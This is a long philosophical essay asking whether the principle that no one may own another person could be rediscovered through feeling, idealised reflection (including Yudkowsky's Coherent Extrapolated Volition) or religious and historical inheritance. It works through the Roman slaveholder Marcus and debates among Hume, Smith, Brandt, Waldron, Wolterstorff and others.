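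The practical argument for keeping goodness has the same gap as Hume's convention. On that argument, Albert should keep his promises to neighbours because he needs their trust. A planter whose slaves cannot leave, sue or vote needs their trust much less, and he can sell a child without losing the trust of other planters. If "no one may own another person" is only a useful message, it is least useful to slaveholders, whose behaviour most needs to change.

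### Feelings that come from teaching

Steven Byrnes, replying to Wentworth, argued that the contrast leaves out norms that people have internalised. He described a twelve-year-old girl who thinks a certain style of dress is extremely cool. She picked this up from older teenagers and celebrities, but her enthusiasm is sincere, and she would be insulted if anyone told her she was only copying. When her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, she rolls her eyes. She also likes to arrange her pillows in a particular way, which nobody taught her. Byrnes thought Wentworth had contrasted norms like kindness with desires like the pillow arrangement, and had ignored norms like the style of dress.

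Wentworth answered that the girl values the style if the thought of wearing it appeals to her in itself. If she is mostly anxious about fitting in, or longs to be liked, then being liked is what she values.

Another commenter went further, arguing that Wentworth defines one group of values by how people experience them and the other by where they came from. That is like dividing computers into laptops and machines that run Unix, an operating system. Many laptops run Unix, and many values that came from other people produce strong feelings. The criticism is sound. A grandmother who weeps at a citizenship ceremony learned from other people what citizenship is, and we can't tell from her tears whether she would have cared about it without their influence.

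Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes one way this learning might work. It proposes that people have a psychological system for acquiring, obeying and enforcing norms, and that a person internalises a rule when this system stores it. The system is largely automatic and partly independent of deliberation and conscious choice. If so, a rule may motivate people even if they don't yearn for what it calls for and never decided to endorse it. Wentworth's test, which is to imagine things and notice whether they appeal, could miss such a rule.

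### Values without yearning, and yearning without values

The commenter who endorses helping sick friends, but feels only annoyance at the thought of delivering their groceries, raised a related problem. Wentworth seems not to have answered him directly. Elsewhere in the thread, Wentworth distinguished things people want for their own sake from the means to those things, which may bring no pleasure. He could say that the shopping is a means to the friend's recovery, and that imagining the recovery does feel good. This reply would cover many cases, but the commenter could still think he ought to help a friend he has grown tired of.

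Yearning also tends to fade once people have what they value. One reader pointed out that a new relationship produces much more yearning than the same relationship ten years later, even though the later one matters more to him. Similarly, someone who has always lived under equal laws may feel nothing when she imagines them, and discover how much she cares only when a government starts to take them away.

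A different commenter asked Wentworth to compare the gay man with a heroin addict in a society that condemns heroin. Each wants something that other people condemn, and each may hate himself for it, so their situations look alike on Wentworth's definitions. The commenter thought the two men differed in what they want to want. The addict is right that he would rather not have the craving, whereas the gay man may be wrong to think he wants to be rid of his attraction. To draw this distinction, an account of values has to include a person's judgments about his desires as well as the desires themselves. People make those judgments partly by using explicit principles.

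### The sadist

In the thread, Wei Dai raised the best-known objection to views of this type. Suppose a man greatly enjoys torturing animals, but everyone around him has taught him that it is wrong. On Wentworth's definitions, torturing animals is one of the man's values and the prohibition is only "goodness", so it seems he should obey the prohibition only if doing so lets him torture more animals in the long run.

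Wentworth first gave the man a practical reason to refrain, which is that other people hate cruelty to animals and he probably wants to keep his friends. Wentworth then went further and accepted that if nearly all people enjoyed torturing animals, they should do so *according to their own values*. He thought people resist this conclusion mainly because they want their own values to be the one true universal good. In another exchange, Wentworth said he would wish a sociopath luck in fulfilling his values and also try to stop him, because Wentworth wants other people to have good lives too.

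*Response to nostalgebraist* takes the same view. Its author would have valued suffering if born a sadist, but intends to oppose sadists anyway. This is consistent, and it shows that someone who denies universal moral truth can still fight cruelty as hard as anyone else. But such a person can tell the sadist he is mistaken only if he has a fact wrong. Hume faced the same difficulty with the "sensible knave", who keeps the rules of justice except when he can profit safely by breaking them. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an argument that would satisfy the knave.

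Dai objected partly to Wentworth's confidence, saying in the thread that Wentworth was spreading a disputed theory among readers who were unlikely to examine it carefully. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Dai borrows a warning from cryptography, where experts advise against relying on home-made ciphers because amateurs cannot see the flaws in their own designs. The warning applies equally to people who are sure that their principles are objectively true.

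### Whether kindness was taught

Wentworth thinks cases like the sadist are rare. He said that most people like it when others do well and feel terrible when they have cheated someone, so they have little reason to fear one another's real values. The reader who thinks people owe most of their empathy to moral teaching replied that this depends heavily on the culture, since in most times and places people thought wars of conquest were glorious, and slavery and serfdom were common. The reader also claimed that early Christians built the first orphanages, and that before then people usually disposed of orphans.

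The claim about orphans is too sweeping. Classical Athens, for example, raised the sons of citizens killed in war at public expense, though Athenians also bought and sold the children of foreigners. This example supports the reader's broader point that kindness to one's own group does not automatically extend to strangers, but it does not show that teaching created empathy. People may only have been taught whom to feel it for, which is closer to Hume's view that nature supplies the materials.

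Wentworth then conceded that culture installs some of people's actual values, and said this does not make those values bad or fake. But he denied that this was a reason to keep goodness as a whole. He argued that moral teaching has told people very different things over the centuries and encourages cooperation no more reliably than feelings do. The reader thought this overstated, because his sense of what is good often tracks other people's interests, while his desires mostly track his own. He also asked what would stop people from cheating one another if nobody listened to moral teaching, and whether Wentworth meant to rely on police or money.

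The history of slavery gives some support to each side. Some preachers and teachers defended slavery while others attacked it, so moral teaching does not in itself favour equal rights. But planters' feelings did not lead most of them to free anyone either.

### What Wentworth's concession leaves

Dai mentioned Communists who yearned for communism so much that they endured torture for it. Wentworth agreed that once an idea triggers the feelings directly, it has become part of a person's actual values. He compared such an idea to heroin, which people have reason to avoid beforehand because it would overwrite what they now want. But he saw no particular reason, from the person's own point of view, to undo the change afterward. The comparison makes moral education look bad, and addicts who long to be free of their craving are a counterexample to his last claim.

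After this concession, a norm's origin no longer decides whether it is a value. The remaining difference is between norms that people feel and norms that they only repeat or obey. Two men might sign a petition against the slave trade in the same chapel, one because he has lain awake thinking about the trade since he heard a sermon, and the other because his neighbours are watching. The first man values ending the trade, even though he got that value from a preacher, while the second values his neighbours' good opinion. Their signatures look the same, so public agreement with a declaration of rights is weak evidence that people value those rights.

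The first man may still care about the captives rather than any principle. If it also troubles him that someone owns a slave who seems content, he cares about the rule as well as the suffering. Wentworth's theory allows for this. He told Dai that a person's values are the things in the world that trigger the feelings, not the feelings themselves, and a law, or the absence of owners and slaves, could be one of those things.

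One commenter observed that people's feelings often respond to principles stated in language, and take full effect only through a partly verbal internal debate. A man can picture a ship full of captives without any general idea of rights. But he probably needs the sentence "no one may own anyone," or something equivalent, to long for a world where that is true even for people he will never picture, just as Ruth needs her rule.

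## The case that principles can be recovered from emotion and facts

At some point, someone thought of the principle that no one may own another person without having heard it before. If that person had only ordinary feelings, some facts about slavery and the ability to reflect, other people who had these could perhaps think of it again. One family of theories describes this reflection as idealisation, and holds that the right values are the ones people would have if they were fully informed, clear-thinking and consistent. The theories differ over how much people must start with, which largely determines whether their reflection would lead to equal rights.

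### Impartial observers

Hume's friend Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), started from people's ability to imagine themselves in someone else's place. If a woman imagines being cheated as her neighbour was and finds that she would be just as angry, she approves of his anger. To judge their own conduct, people imagine how it would look to a well-informed stranger with no stake in it, whom Smith called the impartial spectator. This change of viewpoint corrects their ordinary sympathy, and they approve or disapprove based on the corrected feeling.

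Adam Smith thought that sympathy would be much too weak without correction by an imagined impartial spectator. A kind-hearted European who heard that an earthquake had swallowed China would express sorrow and sleep soundly, though he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of letting all those people die to save the finger. Smith attributed this horror to "reason, principle, conscience", by which he meant the spectator within.

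People form general moral rules after reacting to particular cases. They see murders, feel horror, and conclude that all such acts are wrong. They can then rely on the rule when self-interest clouds their judgment. If rules arise this way, people who forgot them could form them again. But what horrifies people depends partly on what they are used to. Adam Smith pointed out that the Greeks left unwanted babies outdoors to die, and that even Plato and Aristotle saw nothing wrong with it.

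The American philosopher Roderick Firth described the spectator more exactly in 1952. His ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine them all vividly, favours no particular person, has no passions directed at particular people, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. An act is right if any such observer would approve of it.

Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, doubted that all ideal observers would agree, because normal people react differently to the same facts. He had done fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, whose children played with captive birds so roughly that the birds soon died. The adults seemed not to mind, and Brandt could find no belief, such as that birds feel no pain, to explain why their reaction differed from his.

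### Desires that survive the facts

Brandt's own theory, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), starts with whatever a person happens to want and does not require impartiality. The person's desires go through what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, which means repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant facts at the moments when they matter. Nobody may praise or scold the person or tell him what is good, because only the facts are supposed to change his desires. For example, a man who went hungry as a child may hoard money long after he has become rich. His fear of hunger may fade if he keeps picturing his bank balance and the price of food whenever it returns. Brandt called the desires that remain after this process rational, and then asked what moral code people with such desires would support for a society they expected to live in.

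The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that picturing facts vividly can distort our desires as well as correct them. Someone who kept picturing his companions' digestive systems might lose all desire to eat with them, but enjoying dinner in company is not irrational.

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith added a demand for coherence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In his process, a person corrects their beliefs and then looks for more general desires that would explain and justify their particular ones, much as a scientist looks for a theory behind scattered observations. People have reason to do what they would all want done in a given set of circumstances if they were fully rational, so the theory depends on everyone ending up wanting the same thing.

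### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a process of this kind for deciding what a very powerful AI should do. The process starts with the minds of everyone alive and works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

Yudkowsky uses a man called Fred to illustrate what someone wants on reflection. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so if he knew more, he would ask for box B. Fred also decides to kill a man called Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people, but really because Fred hates him. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who does not hate. That person would be horrified by the murder, so Yudkowsky does not count it as something Fred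 wants on reflection.

The AI would then act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong and clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%, so this is not a simple majority vote. If the wishes are too chaotic to work out, the attempt should fail safely.

The process produces a set of wishes rather than a list of rules. Yudkowsky opposed giving an AI a few commandments because he thought they make sense only to someone who already has human emotions, and that any short list omits most of what people care about. But he expected the process to correct moral mistakes. Slavery once seemed normal and harmless, he wrote, and people today probably accept something that would horrify them if they thought further.

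His later essay *The Meaning of Right* (2008) treats rightness as a calculation too large for anyone to write down. The calculation includes the arguments that would persuade people if they heard them. On this view, opposition to slavery could be implicit in the values of people who have never considered it, and someone who forgot the principle would still have the same values as long as the old arguments would still persuade her. The principle is then recoverable by definition for anyone the arguments would persuade, but this doesn't settle how many people they would persuade.

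### A Roman slaveholder learns the facts

Suppose Marcus owns forty slaves and an olive farm near Capua. Last spring he sold the son of one of the slaves, Chreste, to pay for a new roof. He now learns every fact about his slaves' lives, including what Chreste thinks about at night.

If Marcus believed that some people are slaves by nature, he will have to give up that belief. But he probably never doubted that slaves can suffer. Roman courts normally accepted a slave's testimony only under torture, which would have made no sense if slaves felt no pain.

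The facts about Chreste may make him pity her. They may also show him how to control her, since he now knows how much she fears losing her daughter too. Even if he does pity her and buys the boy back, he is still far from accepting the principle that no one may own another person.

He would have to care about the field hands he rarely sees, and then about other people's slaves. He would also have to object to ownership itself, because his pity for Chreste may end once her son is home. He would have to think that slaves have a claim to freedom. Roman masters often freed slaves as a reward and did not think this cast doubt on slavery. Finally, he would have to give up every exception, including the one for prisoners whom the army could have killed. More facts about slaves' lives might encourage him to take these steps, but learning another fact is not itself one of them.

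Online commenters on Yudkowsky's theory disagreed about this sort of case. One defender held that Romans accepted slavery because they had not grasped deeply enough what it meant. He thought that learning everything modern people know would change the Romans' minds, whereas learning everything the Romans knew would not make modern people favour slavery. A critic found this preposterous, pointing out that many Romans were former slaves and Roman soldiers risked being captured and sold, yet they accepted slavery, while white Americans who ran no such risk campaigned against it.

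The critic is right about former slaves. Pliny the Elder mentions one, Gaius Caecilius Isidorus, who left 4,116 slaves in his will. Brandt could reply that Isidorus probably never vividly pictured the lives of 4,116 people, and that remembering one's own slavery differs from imagining someone else's. That is a fair defence of Brandt's method, but it requires accepting that ignorance of what slavery was like does not explain why Romans tolerated it.

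### From "my family matters" to "everyone matters"

The defender admitted that Romans might also have needed to work out that people are equal. The critic answered that this was the moral belief the Romans lacked, so the defender tried to derive it.

His argument, applied to Marcus, starts with the question of whether Marcus's daughter matters. Marcus says she does, and that she would still matter if he forgot her. Her value therefore does not depend on his knowing her, and people he has never met may have value in the same way. On this account, people are born caring about their families and wanting to be consistent, and together these lead them to conclude that everyone matters.

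The critic replied that things have value *to* someone. Marcus values his daughter and a stranger in Parthia does not, and neither is mistaken. The question about forgetting does not change this. Marcus can want now for his daughter to be safe even if he later loses his memory, just as he can want this for her after his death. Both wishes are about her, so he can have them and feel nothing for Chreste's son without contradicting himself.

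As with Gewirth's derivation, Marcus gets into difficulty only if he gives a reason that also covers Chreste's son, such as that it is cruel to part a child from its mother. He could say instead that fathers should protect their own children. That rule applies to everyone, and he can follow it while selling other people's children.

The Romans even had an impartial rule of sorts about slavery. Anyone taken in war could become a slave, and Roman law treated a citizen captured by the enemy as a slave until he returned. Someone in the online debate compared this to prison, which people can dread for themselves without wanting to abolish.

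Yudkowsky uses a similar test of fairness. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it is fair for Dennis to own the world, and answers that he would delete people's names from any advice they gave him. Dennis has nothing left to propose once his name is removed. But the rule that the winners of a war may own the losers contains no names, so it passes the test.

In a more demanding test, Marcus would choose a rule without knowing whether he will be the owner or the slave. Most people would then reject slavery, though someone willing to take the risk might not. But consistency does not require Marcus to take this test. To take it, he must already think that a slave's interests count as much as his own, and "everyone's interests count equally" is itself an explicit moral principle. If the argument depends on that principle, it assumes most of what it was supposed to recover.

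Impartiality might still come from feeling. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky imagines three people who find a pie and disagree about how to divide it. He thinks the idea of taking a third each will occur to all of them, even if one is a psychopath who insists on the whole pie. He does not expect any argument to persuade every possible mind, but he hopes humans will broadly agree because most of them share such intuitions of symmetry. If he is right, the people in the forgetting experiment would still have a sense of fairness to build on.

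The sense of fairness works best among people who already regard one another as equals. If Marcus and his two brothers inherited thirty slaves, they could take ten each and feel they had been perfectly fair.

Adam Smith and Firth avoid the problem of deriving impartiality by making their observers impartial from the start. Even this may not be enough to produce rights. An impartial observer might approve of slavery if it made a great many people much better off and the slaves were fairly content. To reject it in that case, the observer would also have to think that each person has a claim that other people's gains cannot outweigh. Adam Smith comes closer to this than Firth, because his spectator shares a wronged person's resentment, and a slave can resent being property even when his owner treats him well.

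### The coherent Caligula

Gibbard imagined a version of the notoriously cruel Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer, knows all the facts and never contradicts himself. Brandt's therapy would not cure him, because vividly picturing his victims' pain would only strengthen his desire to cause it.

The American philosopher Sharon Street thinks this Caligula would have reason to torture people. She is a constructivist, meaning she thinks a person's reasons are whatever follows from what that person already values. *Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden, 2018) contrasts her with the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who thinks that reasoning about what to do commits everyone to the moral law. Street replies that a person's reasons depend on "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points". She also stresses that the coherent Caligula would be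 very unlike any real human being. Real people have similar reasons because they share a human nature. So Street can accept that opposition to slavery follows from what most people value, but not that it must follow for every possible reasoner.

She takes the same view of Derek Parfit's imaginary character who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses her reading of one version of him, whose preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets the operation he arranged. His earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. The same is true of a Roman who defends slavery until pirates capture him and then decides that it was always wrong. If he can see the change coming, he has some reason to reconsider now. A Roman who expects only to regret his bad luck, and not to change his mind about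 slavery, has no such conflict.

*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) quotes Michael Smith's claim that statements about what people have reason to do can be true only if all fully rational creatures would converge in their desires. Smith therefore cannot accept a fully rational Caligula, because even one exception would mean that nobody has reasons in his sense.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman described a successful criminal who sees no reason not to rob people. Michael Smith accused this criminal of intellectual arrogance for holding on to his opinion when nearly everyone disagrees with him. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this answer is inadequate, because a theory that requires unanimity remains vulnerable to any sensible knave of the kind Hume described. Smith's answer also implies that the first people to condemn slavery outright were arrogant,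 since they too held on to an opinion that nearly everyone rejected.

Michael Smith's evidence for convergence, quoted in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, was the historical claim that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sobel argues that Smith justifies neither his expectation of convergence nor his claim that reasons require it. *Converging on values* (1999) gives further reasons to doubt that all agents would come to share the same desires.

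Michael Smith has since changed his approach. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he says that the book gave the wrong account of how people can criticise one another's basic desires, and that a better account starts from what it is to be an agent. In other recent work he argues that an ideal agent must have certain desires, just as a good toaster must be able to toast bread. These include a desire not to interfere with any rational agent's use of their rational capacities, and a desire that agents have such capacities to use. Owning people constantly interferes with their use of those capacities. If the argument worked, Caligula would be a defective agent however coherent he was, and Marcus could discover that slavery was wrong without feeling any pity for Chreste.

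It is easy to see why Marcus needs his own capacities and should not sabotage his future self, but much harder to show that being a good agent requires him to give Chreste the same protection. Lindeman's *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* offers a limited defence of functional constitutivism against Michael Bukowski, who argued that Michael Smith cannot support several of the theory's key premises.

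In *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, Lenman argues that people can take their moral commitments completely seriously without a guarantee that every rational being would agree. This seems right, and it makes Caligula less important to the forgetting experiment than he first seems. The people in the experiment have ordinary human emotions, so they could recover the principle even if no argument would ever persuade Caligula, though Marcus is the harder case because he is an ordinary person.

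### How the order and method of reflection matter

Marcus might reach different conclusions from the same facts depending on the order in which he learns them. Suppose he first learns about Chreste's grief and then about the revolt of Spartacus, which began with an escape from a gladiator school and ended with the Romans crucifying six thousand prisoners. He may see the revolt as something desperate people do. But if he learns about the revolt first, he may see Chreste's grief as a warning that she is dangerous. A defender of idealisation can tell him to consider the facts in every order, but by then he may already love or fear Chreste's family, and he will not look at the facts as he did at first.

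Yudkowsky acknowledges this kind of problem. Reasonable ways of setting up the process might all lead to the same outcome, or to different "self-consistent attractors", stable outcomes that each look best by their own standards. Even a bird singing outside a programmer's window might affect the result. He was willing to accept several outcomes as long as people would find life good in the one they got. But people in different outcomes might disagree about what a good life is, and a slaveholding society could be quite satisfied with its own idea of one.

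His instruction to extrapolate towards the people we wish we were also depends on whom people admire. It works for Fred because he already admires people who do not hate. In *On Mercy*, the Roman philosopher Seneca called pity the failing of a weak mind and recommended helping people calmly instead. A landowner who remembered only the criticism of pity might wish he felt less for Chreste. If he became the man he wanted to be, he would lose the feeling most likely to make him question slavery.

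Whom Marcus talks to also matters. If he reflects only with other landowners, nobody may ever challenge the rule that captives are property. Yudkowsky's process would include the slaves from the beginning, and they would presumably object. But including everyone already assumes something close to equality. It is a moral choice about whose wishes count, as Yudkowsky partly recognises when he writes that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision".

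Walden says reflection is also influenced by what social scientists call schemas, shared patterns of thought that people absorb from their society. In his example, Igor arrives at a museum, sees a row of people standing, and joins the end of it. He sees the row as a queue, so walking past it never occurs to him. Marcus may just as automatically see Chreste as someone who takes orders. Walden compares schemas to grammar, which people cannot change just by deciding to. If this is right, Marcus could learn thousands of facts about Chreste and fit every one into his picture of her as a slave. Whoever designs his reflection must decide whether to remove the schema or treat it as part of how he thinks.

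Making him more coherent would not necessarily help either. *Value evolution*, an online essay, argues that reflection has not brought values closer to a stable balance, and that the warriors of the *Iliad* had a more consistent code than Christians who tried to love their enemies. Commenters rejected much of the essay's history, and one pointed out that idealisation resolves conflicts among people's present values and does not forecast their future values. Even so, the *Iliad* is a good example of coherence without equal rights. Achilles and Agamemnon quarrel over which of them should have the captive Briseis, but neither questions whether anyone should have her.

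If Marcus did come to oppose slavery after enough processing, someone could still ask whether the new view was really his. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random pattern in a simulation will eventually die out. Turning the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist would change him so much that it is hard to say he wanted this all along. Yudkowsky answers by measuring what he calls distance, which is short if a person would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion, medium if it would seem obvious only after long education and argument, and long if the person would find it incomprehensible. For Marcus, "no one may own another person" is probably at medium distance, because he can understand the sentence but would have to change a good deal before it seemed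 obvious.

A commenter on *Value evolution* suggested that a modern person who travelled to ancient Rome would be horrified by slavery, while a Roman who travelled to the present would mostly wonder how anyone managed without slaves. Others doubted this, since the Roman might be just as horrified to see women in authority over men. But if the first commenter is right about slavery, and Marcus wanted slaves only to get his olives picked, he might free all forty as soon as he saw a harvesting machine and still believe he had been entitled to own them.

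## The case that universal rights are a historical inheritance

Marcus could learn every fact about Chreste and still lack the idea that she had a claim to be free. Many scholars think people have that idea only because of a particular past. Some say it came from belief in a God who made and loves everyone, and that it loses its support without that belief. Others give a secular account, in which universal rights appeared late, through events that could easily have gone differently. The religious account is mainly about what justifies rights, while the secular one is about when and why people began to believe in them.

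### Equality before God

In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche mocked the novelist George Eliot and other English freethinkers for giving up God while clinging all the harder to Christian morals. He argued that anyone who gives up the Christian faith loses the right to its morality, because the two belong to one connected system. Christianity teaches that only God can know what is good for human beings, so its morality is a command from outside the human world and "stands and falls with faith in God".

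Two years earlier, in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche had told a story about where this morality came from. Ancient nobles called themselves and their strength good, and called common people bad, by which they meant little more than lowly. The people they dominated could not fight back, so they took revenge by calling the nobles' strength evil and their own poverty and humility good. Nietzsche called this the slave revolt in morality. He thought the revolt had succeeded through Christianity and that modern democrats were Christianity's heirs.

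Nietzsche found the nobles crude and thought nobody could go back to their way of thinking, according to a commenter who has published on him and is quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Nietzsche*. Readers often think he was recommending such a return, but he wanted to show that moral ideas had changed before, so that people would feel free to create new ones.

The story is weak as history. Stoic philosophers also taught that all human beings share in reason and are related to one another. Epictetus, one of these Stoics, had been a slave, but another, Marcus Aurelius, was an emperor and had few people above him to resent. Even where resentment did lead people to demand equality, it may have been a reasonable response to how others treated them. Chreste, for example, has good reason to resent the man who sold her son.

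Nietzsche's claim about faith is harder to dismiss, and supporters of equality have made it too. In *God, Locke, and Equality* (2002), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes equality as a policy aim, such as equal incomes, from basic equality, the idea that all human beings are one another's equals. Modern philosophers have written a great deal about equality as an aim but very little about basic equality, partly because they find its denial too offensive to take seriously. The English philosopher John Locke had to address it because his opponent Sir Robert Filmer held that in any group of people, one man has a natural right to be king of the rest. Most respectable people in the seventeenth century agreed with Filmer.

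Locke answered that God had created people in a state of equality, with no natural power over one another. On Waldron's reading, this theology was essential to the argument. Locke doubted that nature divides creatures into species with sharp boundaries, so he could not just say that all humans are equal. He also knew how much people differ in intelligence. He needed a reason to set a threshold and ignore every difference above it. His reason was that anyone who can understand that God exists can also understand that they must answer to him. A ploughman can do this as well as a professor. God has sent both of them into the world on his own business, so neither exists for the other's use. Without God, it is unclear why the threshold should fall there, or why a professor's greater intelligence should not entitle him to rule.

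In *Towards a Secular Lockean Liberalism* (2005), a reply to Waldron's book, the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman quotes Waldron's doubt that anyone today can defend basic equality without some religious foundation. In *Response to critics* (2005), Waldron went a little further and suggested that equality did not develop from purely secular premises and cannot survive on them, though he said a full defence of this claim would need another book.

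Belief in God was not enough to make people egalitarians. Filmer took his case for kings from the Bible, arguing that they inherited the authority God had given Adam. Locke thought that captives taken in a just war could be enslaved, and he owned shares in a company that traded enslaved Africans. Waldron quotes Hastings Rashdall, an English philosopher and Anglican priest, who wrote in the early twentieth century that the well-being, and perhaps the existence, of countless Chinese and black people would have to be sacrificed so that a much smaller number of white people could live a higher life.

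These examples are consistent with Waldron's view that faith may be necessary, since he never said it was sufficient. But they show that Locke's argument depends on believing that God gave nobody natural authority over anyone else, and that belief already contains the principle of equality. A person who had forgotten the principle could read in Genesis that God made human beings in his image and still conclude, as Filmer did, that kings have natural authority over their subjects.

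### Looking for something all humans share

In *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization?*, the American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff (2009) tries to show that secular accounts of human rights fail in a way that cannot be fixed. He holds that people have rights because they have worth, and that violating a right means treating someone in a way that does not fit their worth. For example, a student who has done top-notch work has a right to an A. Since people have human rights just by being human, something about human beings must give them this worth. Wolterstorff thinks it must be something that all humans and no animals have, and that makes each human worth more than any animal.

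The usual candidate, which goes back to Kant, is the capacity to act for reasons. But some higher mammals seem to have it. A philosopher can raise the standard to the capacity to form, follow and revise a plan for one's life, which chimpanzees presumably lack. People with advanced Alzheimer's disease lack it too, so he has to count anyone who has the capacity or once had it. This still leaves out babies, so he adds anyone who will have it if they mature. Some people have had such severe mental impairments since birth that they never will. To include them, he has to say that what matters is belonging to a species whose properly formed members can plan their lives.

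Every human being now qualifies, but the property has become very unimpressive, a trade-off Wolterstorff compares to a seesaw. A healthy chimpanzee can do some reasoning, while a human being who cannot reason only belongs to a species in which others can. Wolterstorff considers the reply that human nature itself has worth, however badly it has developed in a particular person, and answers that he would rather have a Ford that runs than a BMW that does not.

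The political theorist David Johnston objects, in The Immanent Frame's *Justice and theism*, that this misreads Kant, who based dignity on a capacity that a creature either has or lacks, not on how well it reasons. Waldron's later book *One Another's Equals* (2017) develops a similar thought. The historian Samuel Moyn explains in his Commonweal review that Waldron relies on a "range property", which people have fully as long as their abilities fall within a certain range. Similarly, Edinburgh is much farther from the English border than Gretna is, but it is not more in Scotland. This idea is a good answer to anyone who thinks that clever people deserve a higher status. It works less well for a person in a permanent coma, and Waldron accepts that profound disability is a difficulty for his account.

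Part of the difficulty comes from Wolterstorff's requirement that no animal qualify. A man's right not to be tortured does not obviously depend on his being worth more than a chimpanzee, and he loses nothing if torturing the chimpanzee would also wrong it. Without that requirement, a philosopher could start from something simpler, such as being able to suffer or to have one's life go badly, and would not have to keep raising the standard. People who can feel nothing at all would still be excluded, but they are far fewer than the people Wolterstorff's argument seemed to exclude.

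### Whether God's love does better

Wolterstorff sees that religious accounts can have the same problem. If being made in God's image means being able to reason, or to rule over the animals, some human beings do not bear that image. He therefore bases human worth on a relationship that requires no abilities. In his view, God loves every human being equally and permanently, and anyone God loves in this way has great worth.

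In *Against Wolterstorff's Theistic Attempt to Ground Human Rights*, Redmond (2017) traces the later history of this idea. Wolterstorff first compared God's love to the love a boy called Nathan has for an ugly stuffed animal. Nathan knows other toys are nicer, but he is attached to this one. Critics objected that someone who tears up the toy wrongs Nathan, not the toy. By the same reasoning, someone who beats a slave wrongs God, and the slave has no complaint of his own. Slaveholders who thought they owed it to God to be gentle believed much the same thing. Wolterstorff accepted the objection.

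Wolterstorff then proposed that God wants to be friends with human beings. He compares this to a lonely king who decides to make friends with a few of his subjects. Wolterstorff thinks the honour gives them new worth, because other people can now wrong them in a new way, for instance by sneering "Big deal!" at the news. Redmond replies that the sneer is disrespectful to people who already had worth. A man who has just won a car would also have reason to be hurt by it, though nobody thinks the car has increased his worth.

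The new version also has to explain why God seeks friendship with humans and not with crocodiles. Redmond reports the explanation that humans are by nature persons, which makes friendship with God possible. But this relies on the same human nature that Wolterstorff compared to the design of a broken car. A secular philosopher may reasonably ask why human nature can explain why God's choice is not arbitrary but cannot explain why people matter.

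### Perry's challenge and two secular answers

The American legal scholar Michael Perry called the idea of human rights "ineliminably religious" in a 1998 book. He explained why in a 2006 Commonweal article. International declarations affirm the inherent dignity of every human being without stating its source. A Christian can say that each person is a beloved child of God. Secular thinkers tend to believe in neither God nor any other metaphysical order, and Perry does not see how anyone's dignity could be part of such a universe. He grants that many nonbelievers respect human dignity, but he asks what ground they can give for it.

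Perry tests the answer of John Finnis, a Catholic philosopher who wanted his theory to work without religion. Finnis argues that it is unreasonable to treat my own well-being as more valuable than yours merely because it is mine. Perry replies, as Marcus could about his daughter, that my child's well-being may well be more valuable *to me*.

The legal scholar Eric Blumenson (1999), in *Who Counts Morally?*, accuses Perry of applying a double standard. Perry asks secular theories to demonstrate that everyone counts, but asks his own only to explain what the point of believing it would be. The accusation is fair, because "She is a child of God" gives a man a reason to help a stranger only if he already thinks he ought to care for God's children. Blumenson also doubts that a belief needs a foundation that people can put into words. People speak grammatically without knowing the rules, and Blumenson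 is sure that the innocent have a right not to be punished, though he cannot say much more about it. This defence is appealing for a belief that nearly everybody shares, but it would have been of little use to the first opponents of slavery, whose neighbours were equally sure that those opponents were wrong.

James Griffin, in *On Human Rights* (2008), accepted part of the religious diagnosis. Redmond quotes his view that the Enlightenment left people with a secular notion of human rights, whose meaning has not changed since. Griffin thought this left the term so vague that people could use it for almost anything. He proposed basing human rights on personhood, by which he meant the ability to decide what a worthwhile life would be and to try to live it. On this account, people have rights to make their own choices, to pursue them without interference, and to have the minimum education and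 resources they need for those choices to mean much. Slavery violates nearly all of these rights. Griffin accepted that babies and people with advanced dementia do not have human rights on his account, although others have serious duties towards them.

The philosopher John Tasioulas thinks Griffin's theory is too narrow. Torture is wrong because it hurts, as well as because it destroys a person's ability to choose. Tasioulas bases human rights on many interests, including health, friendship, knowledge and freedom from pain, together with the equal status of everyone who has them. An interest produces a right when it is important enough in every human being's case to put other people under a duty. The duty must also be possible to carry out and not too burdensome, so nobody has a right to be loved by a particular person, however much they need it. Because babies have interests, his theory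 includes them more easily than Griffin's does.

Neither theory would convince Marcus, because Griffin assumes that if the ability to choose a life is precious, it is precious in everyone, and Tasioulas includes equal status among his premises. But a ground for rights does not have to persuade every sceptic, and the religious accounts do not do so either. Griffin and Tasioulas show that someone who already thinks other people matter can explain, without mentioning God, which rights people have and why. Perry himself later changed his question. In *The Morality of Human Rights* (2020), he observes that different people may have different reasons for treating everyone "in a spirit of brotherhood", and asks what reason non-theists have.

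Even a sound secular theory might have little influence, and the religious writers also fear what will happen as faith declines. Wolterstorff says he is no prophet, and his worry is limited to the severely impaired and the long run. Johnston calls the broader prediction that the acceptance of rights would collapse "far-fetched", because that acceptance spread in the twentieth century without any great increase in Christian belief. Wolterstorff could answer that secular societies are still relying on their religious inheritance, but unless he said how many generations it should last, no amount of experience could count against him.

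### The search for a starting date

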